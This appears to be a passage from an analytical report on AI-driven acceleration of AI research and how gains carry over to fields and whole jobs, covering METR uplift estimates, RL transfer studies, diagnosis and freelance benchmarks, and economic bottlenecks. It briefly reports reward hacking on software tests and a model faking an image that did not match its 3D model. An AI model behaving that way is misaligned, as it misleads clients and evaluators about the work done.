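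The same uncertainty affects what we can infer from the report about an intelligence explosion. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the feedback loop into three links: better AI must produce more research labour, more labour must produce more effective research, and more research must produce better AI. He thinks the report is strong evidence for the first link and weaker evidence for the other two. The evidence for the first link has shortened his expected time to full automation.

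On the second link, Davidson argues that progress doubled because labour grew while computing power did not accelerate. That would rule out the strictest view of the bottleneck, that extra labour achieves almost nothing without more chips. But if Tadepalli is right that research computing also rose, progress could have doubled even if that view is correct. Davidson thinks chips could still become a constraint later, and that an explosion "could go either way".

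Published figures are not enough to determine whether Anthropic's research computing grew faster. The computing allocation that the company released in September covers only one week in July. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that check halfway through.

### Research work led by AI

Anthropic has also tried to measure how much of its research is done by AI. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes the method. The company drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its internal records for July 2026 and sorted them into 378 detailed categories. Claude then investigated how people and AI did the work in each category, and a separate copy of Claude rated each category on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy.

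By August, AI led about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that AI did most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. AI was at least a collaborator on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously.

The increase in six months is striking, but a share of the work is a poor measure of speed. If AI had done that 26% without taking up any human time and left everything else unchanged, people would have got through only 1.35 times as much work (1 ÷ 0.74). Most of a tenfold uplift would have to come from work that people and AI do together, which the index covers in little detail. The index also relies on Claude to rate Claude's work. A useful check would be to have people rate a few hundred randomly chosen tasks without knowing the AI's ratings.

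### What eight times as much code implies

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026, each contributor merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Thomas Kwa, who works at METR, uses this figure to estimate uplift. He assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps only with coding. In the Cobb–Douglas case, this gives an uplift of the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

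Kwa found that the answer hardly depends on how well additional code can make up for a shortage of other work, such as thinking and planning.

| Elasticity between coding and other work | Speed-up per hour of coding | Time now spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |

The uplift is nearly the same whether or not code can replace other work. If it can't, researchers will spend less time coding, so AI must have made each hour of coding far more productive for total output to rise eightfold. If it can, they will spend most of their time coding, and a smaller gain per hour is enough.

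Kwa lowers his estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7, with a central figure of 2.5, because AI probably speeds up unimportant code more than important code. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions, and he lists several ways in which the true uplift could be below 2. AI may write longer programs to do the same thing. In METR's 2025 trial, software developers allowed to use AI wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task, and correcting for the middle of that range lowers the uplift to about 2. Researchers may also write code that barely matters, such as an elaborate display of how the parts of a project fit together, because it now takes them almost no effort.

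Kwa's figure of 2.5 is far below Cotra's 10, but his covers only help with coding in the spring, while hers covers help with all work in October. Code per person rose from 2.5 times the old level at the end of 2025 to 8 times two quarters later. If it rose by the same factor over the next two quarters, it would reach about 26 times the old level by the end of 2026, which the square-root rule would convert to an uplift of about 5. Help with other work would have to account for the rest of the gap. Otherwise, either the true acceleration is below 2 or additional chips made up the difference.

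### Self-reports and METR's trial with developers

Staff estimates of their own uplift have risen very quickly. According to Kwa, the median answer in Anthropic's survey was 4x in March 2026, seven months before the polls that gave 12x. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, the earlier figure would mean AI was as useful to Anthropic as having every technical employee work four times as fast without it, in meetings as well as at the keyboard. Redwood Research thought it very unlikely that AI was already that useful.

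People also tend to report how much faster they work, but the value of the results matters more. In a METR (2026) survey published in May, the median respondent thought AI tools made their work 3 times as fast but only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. AI encourages people to take on tasks that were not worth doing by hand, and finishing such a task 20 times as fast adds little value. In the October polls, Anthropic's staff used emoji to vote on questions about speed, and METR treated the answers as very loose evidence.

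The best-known reason to distrust self-reports is a 2025 trial in which METR randomly decided which tasks open-source developers could use AI for, then compared how long the tasks took. The developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. They were using early-2025 tools, and Kwa attributes part of their error to inexperience, which is probably no longer a problem at Anthropic.

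METR later found that it could not repeat such a trial because developers were too attached to AI to work without it. Kwa takes this as a sign that AI now helps them a good deal. He is probably right, but their attachment is weaker evidence than it seems, since the developers in the first trial also thought AI was helping them when it wasn't.

Someone who feels 20% faster but is 20% slower, as in the trial, overstates their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff overstated theirs by the same factor, their true speed-up would be 8-fold rather than 12-fold. But the error may differ with such different tools, and it could be much larger for people who now supervise agents and no longer know how long the work would take by hand.

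This problem has little effect on METR's main estimate, which is based on what the models can do rather than how productive their developers feel. But it weakens the main outside support for Cotra's tenfold uplift, and perhaps also METR's attribution to AI, which relied partly on staff interviews.

### Judgement, and the absence of a runaway in public data

Benchmarks mostly contain checkable tasks, which developers can train AI on directly. A model's score might therefore rise twice as fast while its ability to choose a research direction hardly improved. METR acknowledges that the link between its benchmark figures and broader real-world ability is uncertain, so its November assessment does not resolve this doubt.

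METR went further two weeks later in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a study of public models by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially, but that models remain weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding. In one test, models designed new evaluations of AI, which is METR's own work, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did.

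This fits Anthropic's statement in April that the acceleration was in engineering and not in research judgement. It also fits a doubling of overall progress, because a company can gain a great deal from running many more of the experiments its researchers choose. But if the models' judgement improves slowly, the pace will eventually be limited by how many good ideas people have. Anthropic's unreleased models may have better judgement than the public ones that METR tested.

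Naam, writing in September, saw no sign of runaway acceleration in public data. METR's results show why he might have missed the beginning of one. The strongest evidence of a lasting change comes from models the public has never used. He was also looking at developers as a whole, and their acceleration seems to be smaller than Anthropic's alone.

But progress can double in speed without becoming a runaway. METR compared one year with the period before it, and an average of twice the earlier pace could mean that the pace doubled in October 2025 and stayed there, or that it climbed steadily from 1 to 3 times the earlier pace. In the second case, Anthropic's progress is already much faster than the average and still speeding up. One year of such uncertain benchmark scores is hardly enough to distinguish the two cases, so Naam could still be right that the loop is too weak to sustain itself.

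## Which fields would be surpassed first, and whether skill carries over

METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has doubled applies to well-specified tasks, but much valuable work is not well specified. Premise 5 is that AI's gains will carry over to such work with little delay. If they do, AI should surpass people in many fields at about the same time. If they don't, the timing in each field will depend on how easily developers can train AI for it.

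### Why AI improves fastest on checkable tasks

Reinforcement learning takes many attempts. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained models on mathematics in 200 rounds. In each round, a model wrote 16 answers to each of 512 problems, for a total of about 1.6 million scored attempts. This is practical because computers can mark a mathematical answer instantly. If each attempt were a lawsuit that lasted two years, 200 rounds would take 400 years, even if all 8,192 lawsuits in each round ran at once.

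The score also has to be trustworthy, because training strengthens whatever raises it. If a company rewards a model for passing a set of software tests, the model may learn to write code that passes those tests and fails at everything else. Fast progress in a field therefore depends on four conditions:

- Trials are cheap, so that a model can make a great many of them.
- Results come quickly, so that one round of training can build on the last.
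- The score captures what matters, so that a higher score means better work.
- There is enough data, or a good enough simulation, to give the model a start and a supply of practice. A model that never succeeds has no successes to reinforce.

| Field | Cheap trials | Quick results | Score captures what matters | Data or simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Yes: running a program costs very little | Yes: most tests finish within minutes | Partly: tests can miss bad design and security flaws | Yes: a vast amount of public code |
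| Mathematics | Yes: an attempt needs only computing power | Yes: Lean checks proofs automatically | Partly: a valid proof may be of no interest | Yes: papers, textbooks and Mathlib |
| AI research | Partly: small training runs are cheap, frontier runs are not | Partly: hours for small runs, months for the largest | Partly: benchmarks miss some abilities | Yes: papers, code and companies' own records |
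| Chip design | Partly: simulation is cheap, manufacturing is not | Partly: simulation is fast, but making a chip takes months | Mostly: engineers can measure speed, size and power use | Yes: good simulators, though many designs are secret |
| Drug discovery | No: laboratory tests and trials are expensive | No: trials take years | Partly: success in the laboratory often fails to predict success in patients | Partly: much data on proteins, little on effects in people |
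| Medical diagnosis | Partly: practice on old cases is cheap, but doctors can't experiment freely on patients | Partly: some diagnoses become certain in days, others never do | Partly: the right diagnosis may not change the outcome | Partly: many records, but private and incomplete |
| Litigation | No: each case happens once | No: cases take months or years | Partly: a good lawyer can lose a weak case | Partly: many published judgments, few records of strategy |
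| Management | No: a company can't rerun a decision | No: results may take years | No: profits also depend on luck and the market | No: few comparable decisions and no realistic simulator |

Software and mathematics come closest to meeting all four conditions, and AI has made its most striking advances in these fields. Chip design and drug discovery meet only some of the conditions. Genewein and colleagues mention an AI system that improved circuits in chips now in production, and another that looks for new uses for existing drugs by having agents propose hypotheses and compete against each other. Engineers can check a circuit in a simulator, but even the winning hypothesis about a drug remains unconfirmed until someone tests it.

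The entries can change as new tools appear. Mathematics did much worse on quick results before the proof checker Lean, and an accurate simulator of human cells could bring quicker results to drug discovery. Most fields also contain some checkable work. In law, a computer can test whether a quotation appears in the judgment a lawyer cites, and AI could be far better than people at such tasks long before it is better at deciding whether to settle a case.

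People lack feedback in these fields too. A chief executive makes only a few very large decisions in a career and seldom learns what the alternative would have led to. AI may therefore match good managers without practising on millions of decisions, since no manager has done so either. But training AI to be far better than the best managers would be difficult, and telling whether anyone had succeeded would be almost as difficult.

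### Whether AI research resembles proving theorems

The table puts AI research below mathematics, but the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks AI research could follow the same path. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months. He expects it to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field soon after that, and by 2030 at the latest. Earlier that year, he would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away.

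Patel argues that AI is best at mathematics that involves solving well-defined problems through persistence and by connecting ideas from neighbouring fields. This is of limited use to mathematicians, who want new concepts more than a long list of settled conjectures. AI companies, by contrast, want a recipe that makes training cheaper or a model smarter, and they can use it without knowing why it works. Patel adds that the last 15 years of AI progress needed little new theory. His example is the Transformer, which the AI researcher Sholto Douglas believes people could have invented two years earlier, because many researchers had already seen the value of its central idea.

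Nathan Lambert, who also writes about AI research, partly agrees. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) points out that much of the engineering can be measured very well, for example by how fast each chip processes text in training or how much an answer costs to produce. He expects models to be superhuman at engineering large clusters of chips within a few years, and thinks AI could automate research on the first stage of training in two or three years, at least for models of the present kind. But he thinks this will make experiments easier without dramatically changing the nature of the models.

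Ord raises a different objection in the August 2026 essay *Mathematics is Much More than Proof*, arguing that finding the right question can be half the work or more. There are more mathematical statements short enough to fit on one line of a journal than particles in the observable universe. Working through them one by one, a machine that could prove any true statement in a microsecond would not reach the unit distance problem before the stars burned out. Mathematicians must therefore have some way of finding good questions without considering more than a tiny fraction of the bad ones.

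Ord thinks there is very little evidence either way on whether AI can do this. Nobody has a good benchmark for it, so developers also lack good training data and a reliable reward. He considers inventing whole new fields even more important. Curved spaces and spaces with more than three dimensions could have been explained to Euclid in an afternoon, but nobody thought of them for two thousand years. He accepts that AI may learn to do such work, perhaps very quickly.

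Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium problem without being able to ask powerful questions. This is a good reply when somebody has already posed the question, as is often the case in AI research, where "What would make this model cheaper to train?" is worth asking every year. The reply is weaker if progress comes to depend on a new kind of AI that nobody has thought of. The Transformer doesn't settle the matter, because Douglas is judging with hindsight. A system trying thousands of combinations of known ideas might well have found the design early, but small tests would have shown only a fraction of its advantage at full scale.

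Patel's argument also assumes that AI companies can measure progress. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), his colleague Max Farrens reads out an objection from Cindy Wu, who thinks most of the work is turning vague ideas about intelligence into scores that a model can't raise by cheating. Patel answers that there are plenty of suitable measures, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, and how quickly an AI that knew only what people had written before 1700 could work out general relativity.

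Testing how well a model predicts unseen text takes little compute and is hard to fake, but it misses much of what a model can do. GPT-4o and o1 predicted such text almost equally well, although o1 was much more capable. Patel's other measures are closer to what people mean by intelligence, but they take longer and cost more, especially the last, which requires training a new model on old books. Wu is right that this is a difficulty, though companies have made rapid progress with imperfect measures so far.

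Wu also objects that good measures depend on good data. Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared the data and model designs of 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in the first stage of training than better model designs did. Patel says the data improved mainly because researchers got better at filtering it and at generating artificial text. AI researchers can do both without being experts in anything else, so an AI that was good only at AI research could probably do both too.

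Research judgement is easier to check when the result comes quickly. If a researcher predicts that a change will make training 5% cheaper, one experiment can show whether that is right. AI companies have records of many such experiments and could train a model to predict the results from the plans. That may be why AI can already sometimes beat experts at guessing which ideas will work. The decision to spend three years on a new approach is much harder to score, because there are few examples and the result comes late. Patel and Grant Sanderson, who runs the educational channel 3Blue1Brown, discussed how it can take a century in mathematics to verify that a new concept was a breakthrough.

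AI will therefore probably become good at choosing next week's experiments well before it becomes good at choosing a direction for the next several years. Patel's forecast depends only on the first skill, if a long series of well-chosen experiments is enough to reach superintelligence.

### Whether training in one field helps in others

Gains can carry over from one field to another in two ways. Developers can apply a method that worked in one field to another, or a model that improves in one field can improve in others without further training. Methods clearly do carry over. Patel notes that researchers invented the Transformer for translation and now also use it to generate images, and that they first developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming. But a better training method still needs something to train on, so a field must still meet the four conditions. At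 most, a better method relaxes them, for instance by letting a model learn from fewer attempts.

Several recent studies test whether skill carries over. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a small model in different ways, each with 5,000 prompts. For mathematics, a program checked the final answers. Open-ended conversation has no correct answer to check, so they used a reward model, a second AI trained on people's preferences to score whole responses.

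| Training | Mathematics test | Programming test | Conversation test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% |
| Mathematics, with a checker | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% |
| Questions from many subjects, with a checker | 77.6% | 84.2% | 35.1% |
| Conversation, with a reward model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% |

The conversation score is the share of responses that an AI judge preferred to those of a reference model, after adjusting for length. Some skill carried over: training on mathematics made the model much better at conversation, though the improvement was only about half as large as that from training on conversation itself. Training on more questions with checkable answers didn't close the gap. General-Reasoner, a 2025 model trained on 46 times as many questions from a wide range of subjects, scored 30.3%.

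The last row is surprising because training on conversation improved mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics did. *When Domains Interact* (2026) reports something similar. Training a small model on any of four fields raised its mathematics score by about 20 percentage points, but its skill at logic and puzzles hardly improved unless it trained on them. One explanation is that these small models already had much of their mathematical ability from the first stage of training, and almost any further training made them use it. If so, the improvement in mathematics is weak evidence that training in one field creates new skill in another.

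Researchers have disagreed since at least 2025 about whether skill in one field carries over to others. That year, Huan and colleagues reported that training on mathematics can improve a model in other fields, while Yue and colleagues found that trained models solved more problems than the original models on a single try, but fewer when both had many tries. Cheng and colleagues trained two models, Qwen and Gemma, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse.

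Their explanation is that reinforcement learning mostly changes which strategies a model prefers. After training, Qwen used an average of 2.66 different approaches per question, down from 3.24. This improves results on tasks where the favoured approaches work and worsens them on tasks that need the others. But training did more than narrow the model's choices, since 12.7% of the trained model's answers used an approach that the original hadn't used in 16 attempts at the same question.

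Whether training in one field helps or harms performance in another also depends on the fields. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), a survey of training environments, reports that training on mathematics and on logic puzzles improved both, but training on code alone lowered mathematics scores by about 3%. In the experiments by Yin and colleagues, training on mathematics greatly improved programming.

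These studies are good evidence that skill doesn't carry over automatically. They are weaker evidence about the best current systems, which are far larger and train on many kinds of work at once. Lambert reports that several firms selling AI companies practice tasks for reinforcement learning now have revenues above $100 million or even $1 billion. If training on mathematics and code were enough, AI companies would have less reason to spend so much on other practice material. Lambert also reports that many researchers consider much of what the companies buy to be rubbish, but thinks the quality is clearly fixable, which would help in any field where somebody can write good practice tasks.

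Reward models could be used to train AI in the fields at the bottom of the table, since they can score work that no program can check. But they learn from human judgements, so an AI trained with them can improve only as far as people can recognise better work. That limit may be well beyond the best human work, because it is often easier to recognise a good argument or design than to produce one. The method is less promising for business strategy, which experienced people may be unable to judge until years later.

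### Mistakes on simple tasks

A model can be skilled in one field and surprisingly weak in another. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Each group of four questions contains an original and three close variants. On a single try, the five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time. The paper also calculated how often a model would answer all four questions in a group correctly four times each, or 16 correct answers in a row. By that measure, the same five models averaged 86%, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92%.

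Some of this drop is arithmetic. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get 16 answers in a row right only 61% of the time. The models did better than that because their errors were concentrated on particular questions. When a model made mistakes in a group, they were usually all on one of the four questions. It seldom lacked the basic ability, since it reliably solved the other three.

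Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, mostly because models misjudged positions and directions or miscounted objects. Across all the original questions the researchers considered, people did best on the visual ones and worst on those involving mathematics and step-by-step procedures, while the opposite was true of models. More thinking helped much less with visual perception than with reasoning. When the researchers reduced the thinking effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, its consistency fell from 97.5% to 55.1% in mathematics, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% in vision.

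The exam makes models look less reliable than they are on simple tasks in general, because it includes only questions that at least one model had already got wrong. People working without tools got 91% of the final set of original questions right. At that rate, someone would answer four independent questions all correctly only 68% of the time. Kelly and colleagues didn't test people on the variants or ask them the same question repeatedly, so we can't say whether the best models are less consistent than people.

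The results are still evidence against the idea that a system brilliant at mathematics must be at least competent at everything else. A model that can prove theorems but misreads pictures is not ready for work that depends on close observation, such as surgery or laboratory research. But this weakness may not last, since Claude Fable 5.1 gave consistent answers on 50% of the groups and its successor, Claude Fable 5.2, did so on 74%.

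### General models and systems built for one field

Developers can achieve superhuman work in a valuable field by improving a general model until it is good enough at everything, or by building a system for that field alone. AlphaFold and the chess engines are examples of the second approach, and their skill carried over to almost nothing else. Many newer specialised systems combine the two approaches, because they are built around general models.

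Microsoft's medical diagnosis system, MAI-DxO, is one of these. The company's paper *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) describes it, along with a benchmark based on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. In each case, a doctor or an AI starts with only some of the facts and has to decide what to ask, which tests to order and when to settle on a diagnosis. In MAI-DxO, several AI agents act as a panel of doctors who propose diagnoses, argue about them and weigh the likely value of each test against its cost.

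The first version got up to 85.5% of the cases right, while 21 experienced doctors averaged 20%, according to Space Daily's *Microsoft’s experimental AI diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, correctly solved up to 85.5%* (2026). The panel method also raised the accuracy of general models from several companies by an average of 11 percentage points.

Microsoft published results for a newer version in the journal *Science* on 22 October 2026. 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, gives the main figures:

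| Cases | MAI-DxO | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult journal cases, doctors without references | 83% | 22% |
| Difficult journal cases, doctors with textbooks and web search | 83% | 36% |
| Emergency department cases | 80% | 47% |

Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, called the result an important step towards "medical superintelligence", and the company titled its announcement *Building Medical Superintelligence*. In this report's terms, the system would be at most a narrow superintelligence, and the comparison doesn't establish even that. The doctors were general practitioners and general internists working alone, but specialists or teams normally handle cases like these, as Сизов (2026) points out in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*. In the table, the gap is also narrower when doctors can look things up, and narrower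 still in emergency cases.

The test was also a simulation, and EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that it did not establish whether patients would do better. Microsoft is working with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston on a study in a real hospital to compare the system's recommendations with doctors'.

The most useful finding for premise 5 is Сизов's report that much of the improvement in accuracy came from stronger general models, with Microsoft's panel method adding to it. The system did best with OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, neither of which is a specialised medical model. Begeek's *DxO : l'IA de Microsoft affiche des résultats prometteurs pour le diagnostic médical* (2026) adds that the panel method helped only a little in emergency cases. So general progress carried over to diagnosis, and a company could add the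 specialised part fairly quickly.

If other fields work the same way, they won't each need their own AlphaFold. A company could improve an existing specialised system at once by putting a new general model into it, so progress in the field would soon follow general progress. But Microsoft could compare versions of its system because each old case had a known diagnosis. A company building a similar panel of AI managers would have no known answers to check against, so it would struggle to tell whether the panel was better than a single model, or than the managers it was meant to replace.

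## From a superhuman system to a job done better and faster

A system that correctly diagnoses 83% of difficult cases does one step of a doctor's work. Somebody still has to examine the patient, take samples, wait for the laboratory and persuade the patient to accept treatment. Premise 6 is that superhuman skill at steps like diagnosis soon leads to superhuman performance of whole jobs. The main reason to doubt it is that most jobs contain weak links, steps that stay slow and so limit the speed of the whole job.

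### How much one slow step costs

Suppose that a share s of the time a job takes goes on work that AI does k times as fast, and that the rest takes as long as before. The whole job then goes

1 ÷ ((1 − s) + s/k)

times as fast, a rule that computer scientists call Amdahl's law. If k is 100, the job goes about 9 times as fast when s is 0.9, but only twice as fast when s is 0.5. Once AI is that fast, making it faster hardly helps. With s at 0.9, raising k from 100 to a million only lifts the speed-up from 9 to 10. Raising s from 0.9 to 0.99 while k stays at 100 lifts it to 50, so it matters much more how many of the steps AI can do.

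Testing in people limits how much AI can speed up drug development by making discovery faster. An illustrative programme might take twelve years, with four to discover a drug and eight to test it in people. If AI made discovery 100 times faster, the four years would shrink to about two weeks, but the programme would still take just over eight years, so it would be only about 1.5 times as fast as before. Halving the length of the trials would give about the same speedup without using AI in discovery.

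Rentosertib, a drug for a fatal scarring of the lungs, shows the same pattern. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose both the biological target and the molecule, and went from target to molecule in about 18 months. Human trials began around the start of 2022, and *Nature Medicine* published the results of a mid-stage trial with 71 patients in June 2025. Over twelve weeks, patients on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity, while those on a placebo lost 20. The result is encouraging, but the groups were small. Testing the drug this far had taken about twice as long as designing it.

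The formula covers how long a project takes, but not how likely it is to succeed. Only about one in ten drugs that enter human trials reaches patients. If AI raised that to one in five, the same number of trials would yield twice as many drugs, even if each still took eight years. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) reports that 21 of the 24 AI-discovered molecules that had finished the first phase of trials, which mainly tests safety, succeeded, well above the usual rate. In the second phase, which tests whether a drug works, 4 of 10 succeeded, which is about normal. With so few drugs, these figures could easily change, but they suggest that AI has become better at designing safe molecules than at predicting which ones will work.

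### Freelance projects from start to finish

The best evidence on whole paid projects comes from the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark by the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI. According to Epoch AI, it contains 240 real freelance projects in 23 kinds of work, including architecture, video animation and data analysis. Professionals spent over 6,000 hours on them and were paid more than $140,000. Scale AI puts the median project at about 11.5 hours and $200.

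An AI agent gets the client's brief and files and must produce the finished work. Human evaluators then compare it with the paid professional's work. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the evaluators judge the AI's work to be at least as good.

The best agent managed 2.5% in October 2025. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5 in mid-2026, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2 in November. Better models probably explain most of the rise, but the testers also improved the conditions. For the mid-2026 tests, they gave each agent a computer with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project and a second AI that criticised drafts until it approved them. They capped Fable 5's costs at $150 per project, not far below the median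 price of the human work.

On many benchmarks, AI does worse on tasks that take people longer. On this one, a model's success rate stayed level or rose slightly with the time the professional had needed. Models finished some digital art and coding in minutes that would take a person hours, but failed at transcribing music or trying out a video game, which a skilled person does quickly. The part of a job that AI fails at can therefore take a person little time, which makes it easy to overlook when estimating how much of the job AI can do.

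Checking the work is also hard to automate. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and calibrated it to match human evaluators on older models, but the judge overstated the success of two newer models by a factor of 2.3 to 2.9. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom that didn't match its 3D model. A judge could catch this only by opening the 3D model in the right program, and AI judges are still bad at operating such programs.

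An agent's value to a client depends heavily on such checks. Suppose a professional needs 11.5 hours for a project, checking the AI's attempt takes a person one hour, and the professional starts from scratch whenever the AI fails.

| AI's success rate | Human hours per project | Speed-up in human time |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 12.2 | 0.94 |
| 15.8% | 10.7 | 1.1 |
| 41.3% | 7.8 | 1.5 |
| 90% | 2.2 | 5.3 |
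| 99% | 1.1 | 10 |

In October 2025, the AI failed so often that trying it first wasted time. At today's success rate, trying it first saves about a third of the hours, and most of the gain is still to come. If success rates keep rising at roughly this year's pace, AI could go from moderately useful to dominant in this kind of work within a year or two, and employers would see little sign of the change until near the end of that period.

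The benchmark omits much of what a job involves. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that its projects are well defined and fairly self-contained, so a high score would not mean that AI could do all the work of a digital profession. The AI receives a complete brief and does not have to find the client, discover that the client wants something different from the brief, or answer for the result a year later. The benchmark also compares AI with only one professional's work. Matching that work on 41% of projects is well short of superhuman, although an agent that does so in an hour is already superhuman in speed.

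### Safer than people, and off the freeway

Driving is a whole job that AI already does without human help, and by some measures better than people. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) quotes the company's own analysis, which found 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, implying about 185 crashes instead of about 1,025. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study that found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people, over roughly 50 million miles. The studies differ in what they count, but both found that Waymo had far fewer crashes.

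California nevertheless barred Waymo from its freeways on 11 November 2026. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that the cars had repeatedly driven into active construction zones, and that a widely shared video showed one trying to get past police who were holding back traffic. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles called the freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped driving on freeways everywhere, which affected five of its 13 areas, according to Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026). KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that the restriction will last until the company corrects the problems.

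The crash figures and the ban are compatible. Few of the millions of miles behind the average are in construction zones, so a car can be much safer than human drivers overall and still fail in a situation that almost any driver would handle. A person who misreads a road closure endangers the people nearby, but every Waymo car may misread it in the same way, so it makes sense for a regulator to stop all of them. Shared software also makes the fault faster to fix, because one update can correct the whole fleet.

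*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) argues that an economy gains little from automation until most of its weak links are gone. Jones's talk of the same name uses self-driving cars to show how long that takes, since more than 20 years have passed since DARPA, the US defence research agency, held its 2005 robot race. For most of that time, though, the cars were not good enough to carry passengers without a safety driver. The delay is better evidence that mastering the last few difficult situations takes years than that society is slow to accept a superhuman driver.

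### Adoption at the speed of institutions

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that how fast AI spreads through the economy depends on how fast people, organisations and institutions can change. They expect that to take decades, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Their main precedent is electricity. Factory owners first replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and gained little. The big gains came about forty years after the first power stations, once owners had rebuilt factories around many small motors and learned to organise the work differently.

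This is a serious argument about hospitals, schools and government departments, which have rules, unions and old computer systems, but it applies less well to work that people already do at a computer. A firm that sends a brief to a freelancer can send the same brief to an AI agent without rebuilding anything. A sufficiently able AI could also redesign the work, write the manuals and train the staff, whereas electric motors couldn't help plan the new factory.

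Jones offers radiologists as another example of slow change. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training them, because AI would soon read scans better. There are more radiologists now than in 2016, and they earn more. Jones explains that they do much besides reading scans, so automating part of the job can make the rest more valuable. That is plausible, but it can't be the whole explanation, because for much of the decade AI was not clearly better than radiologists even at reading scans.

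Job-loss figures are an uncertain guide to AI adoption. According to Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live*, companies attributed more than 100,000 job cuts to AI in the first half of 2026. That is small compared with the more than 1.5 million people American employers lay off in an ordinary month. The AI count might be too low, because many firms give no reason for their cuts, or too high, because blaming AI sounds better to investors than admitting to weak sales.

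### Weak links in the whole economy

The most careful version of the weak-link argument comes from Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*. They treat the economy as a large number of tasks, each of which either people or machines can do. The tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.3. If machines became infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of GDP, and nothing else changed, output would be

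(1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

times as large. When σ is 0.5, this reduces to 1 ÷ (1 − s), which is Amdahl's law with an infinitely fast AI. Software makes up about 2% of American GDP, and Jones and Tonetti suppose that all cognitive work makes up a third.

| Elasticity between tasks (σ) | Output with infinite software | Output with infinite cognitive work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.01 times | 1.2 times |
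| 0.5 | 1.02 times | 1.5 times |
| 0.75 | 1.06 times | 3.4 times |

At the preferred elasticity, unlimited free cognitive work would make the country less than a fifth richer, because people would still have to do work such as bricklaying and childcare. Even infinite productivity at 95% of all tasks would multiply output by only about 3.6.

These figures are so low partly because the calculation assumes that nobody changes jobs. Cognitive work, as Jones and Tonetti define it, accounts for half of all pay, and the people who used to do it add nothing to the remaining tasks. Tadepalli uses the same kind of model for AI research, with an elasticity of 0.61. If AI did 90% of the tasks and were unlimited, research output could rise about 370-fold with researchers moving to the tasks AI can't do, or about 37-fold with them staying where they were. Retraining lawyers as electricians is slower than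 moving engineers between projects, so the economy as a whole lies somewhere between no movement and full movement, and gets closer to full movement with time.

Jones and Tonetti then let automation spread to new tasks. They estimate that, on a given task, machines have improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people. If no more tasks had been automated after 1950, 87% of the productivity growth since then in American private business would not have happened. Most of that growth has therefore come from automating new tasks rather than from improving machines at old ones. In the model, more automation leads to more ideas, which lead to more automation.

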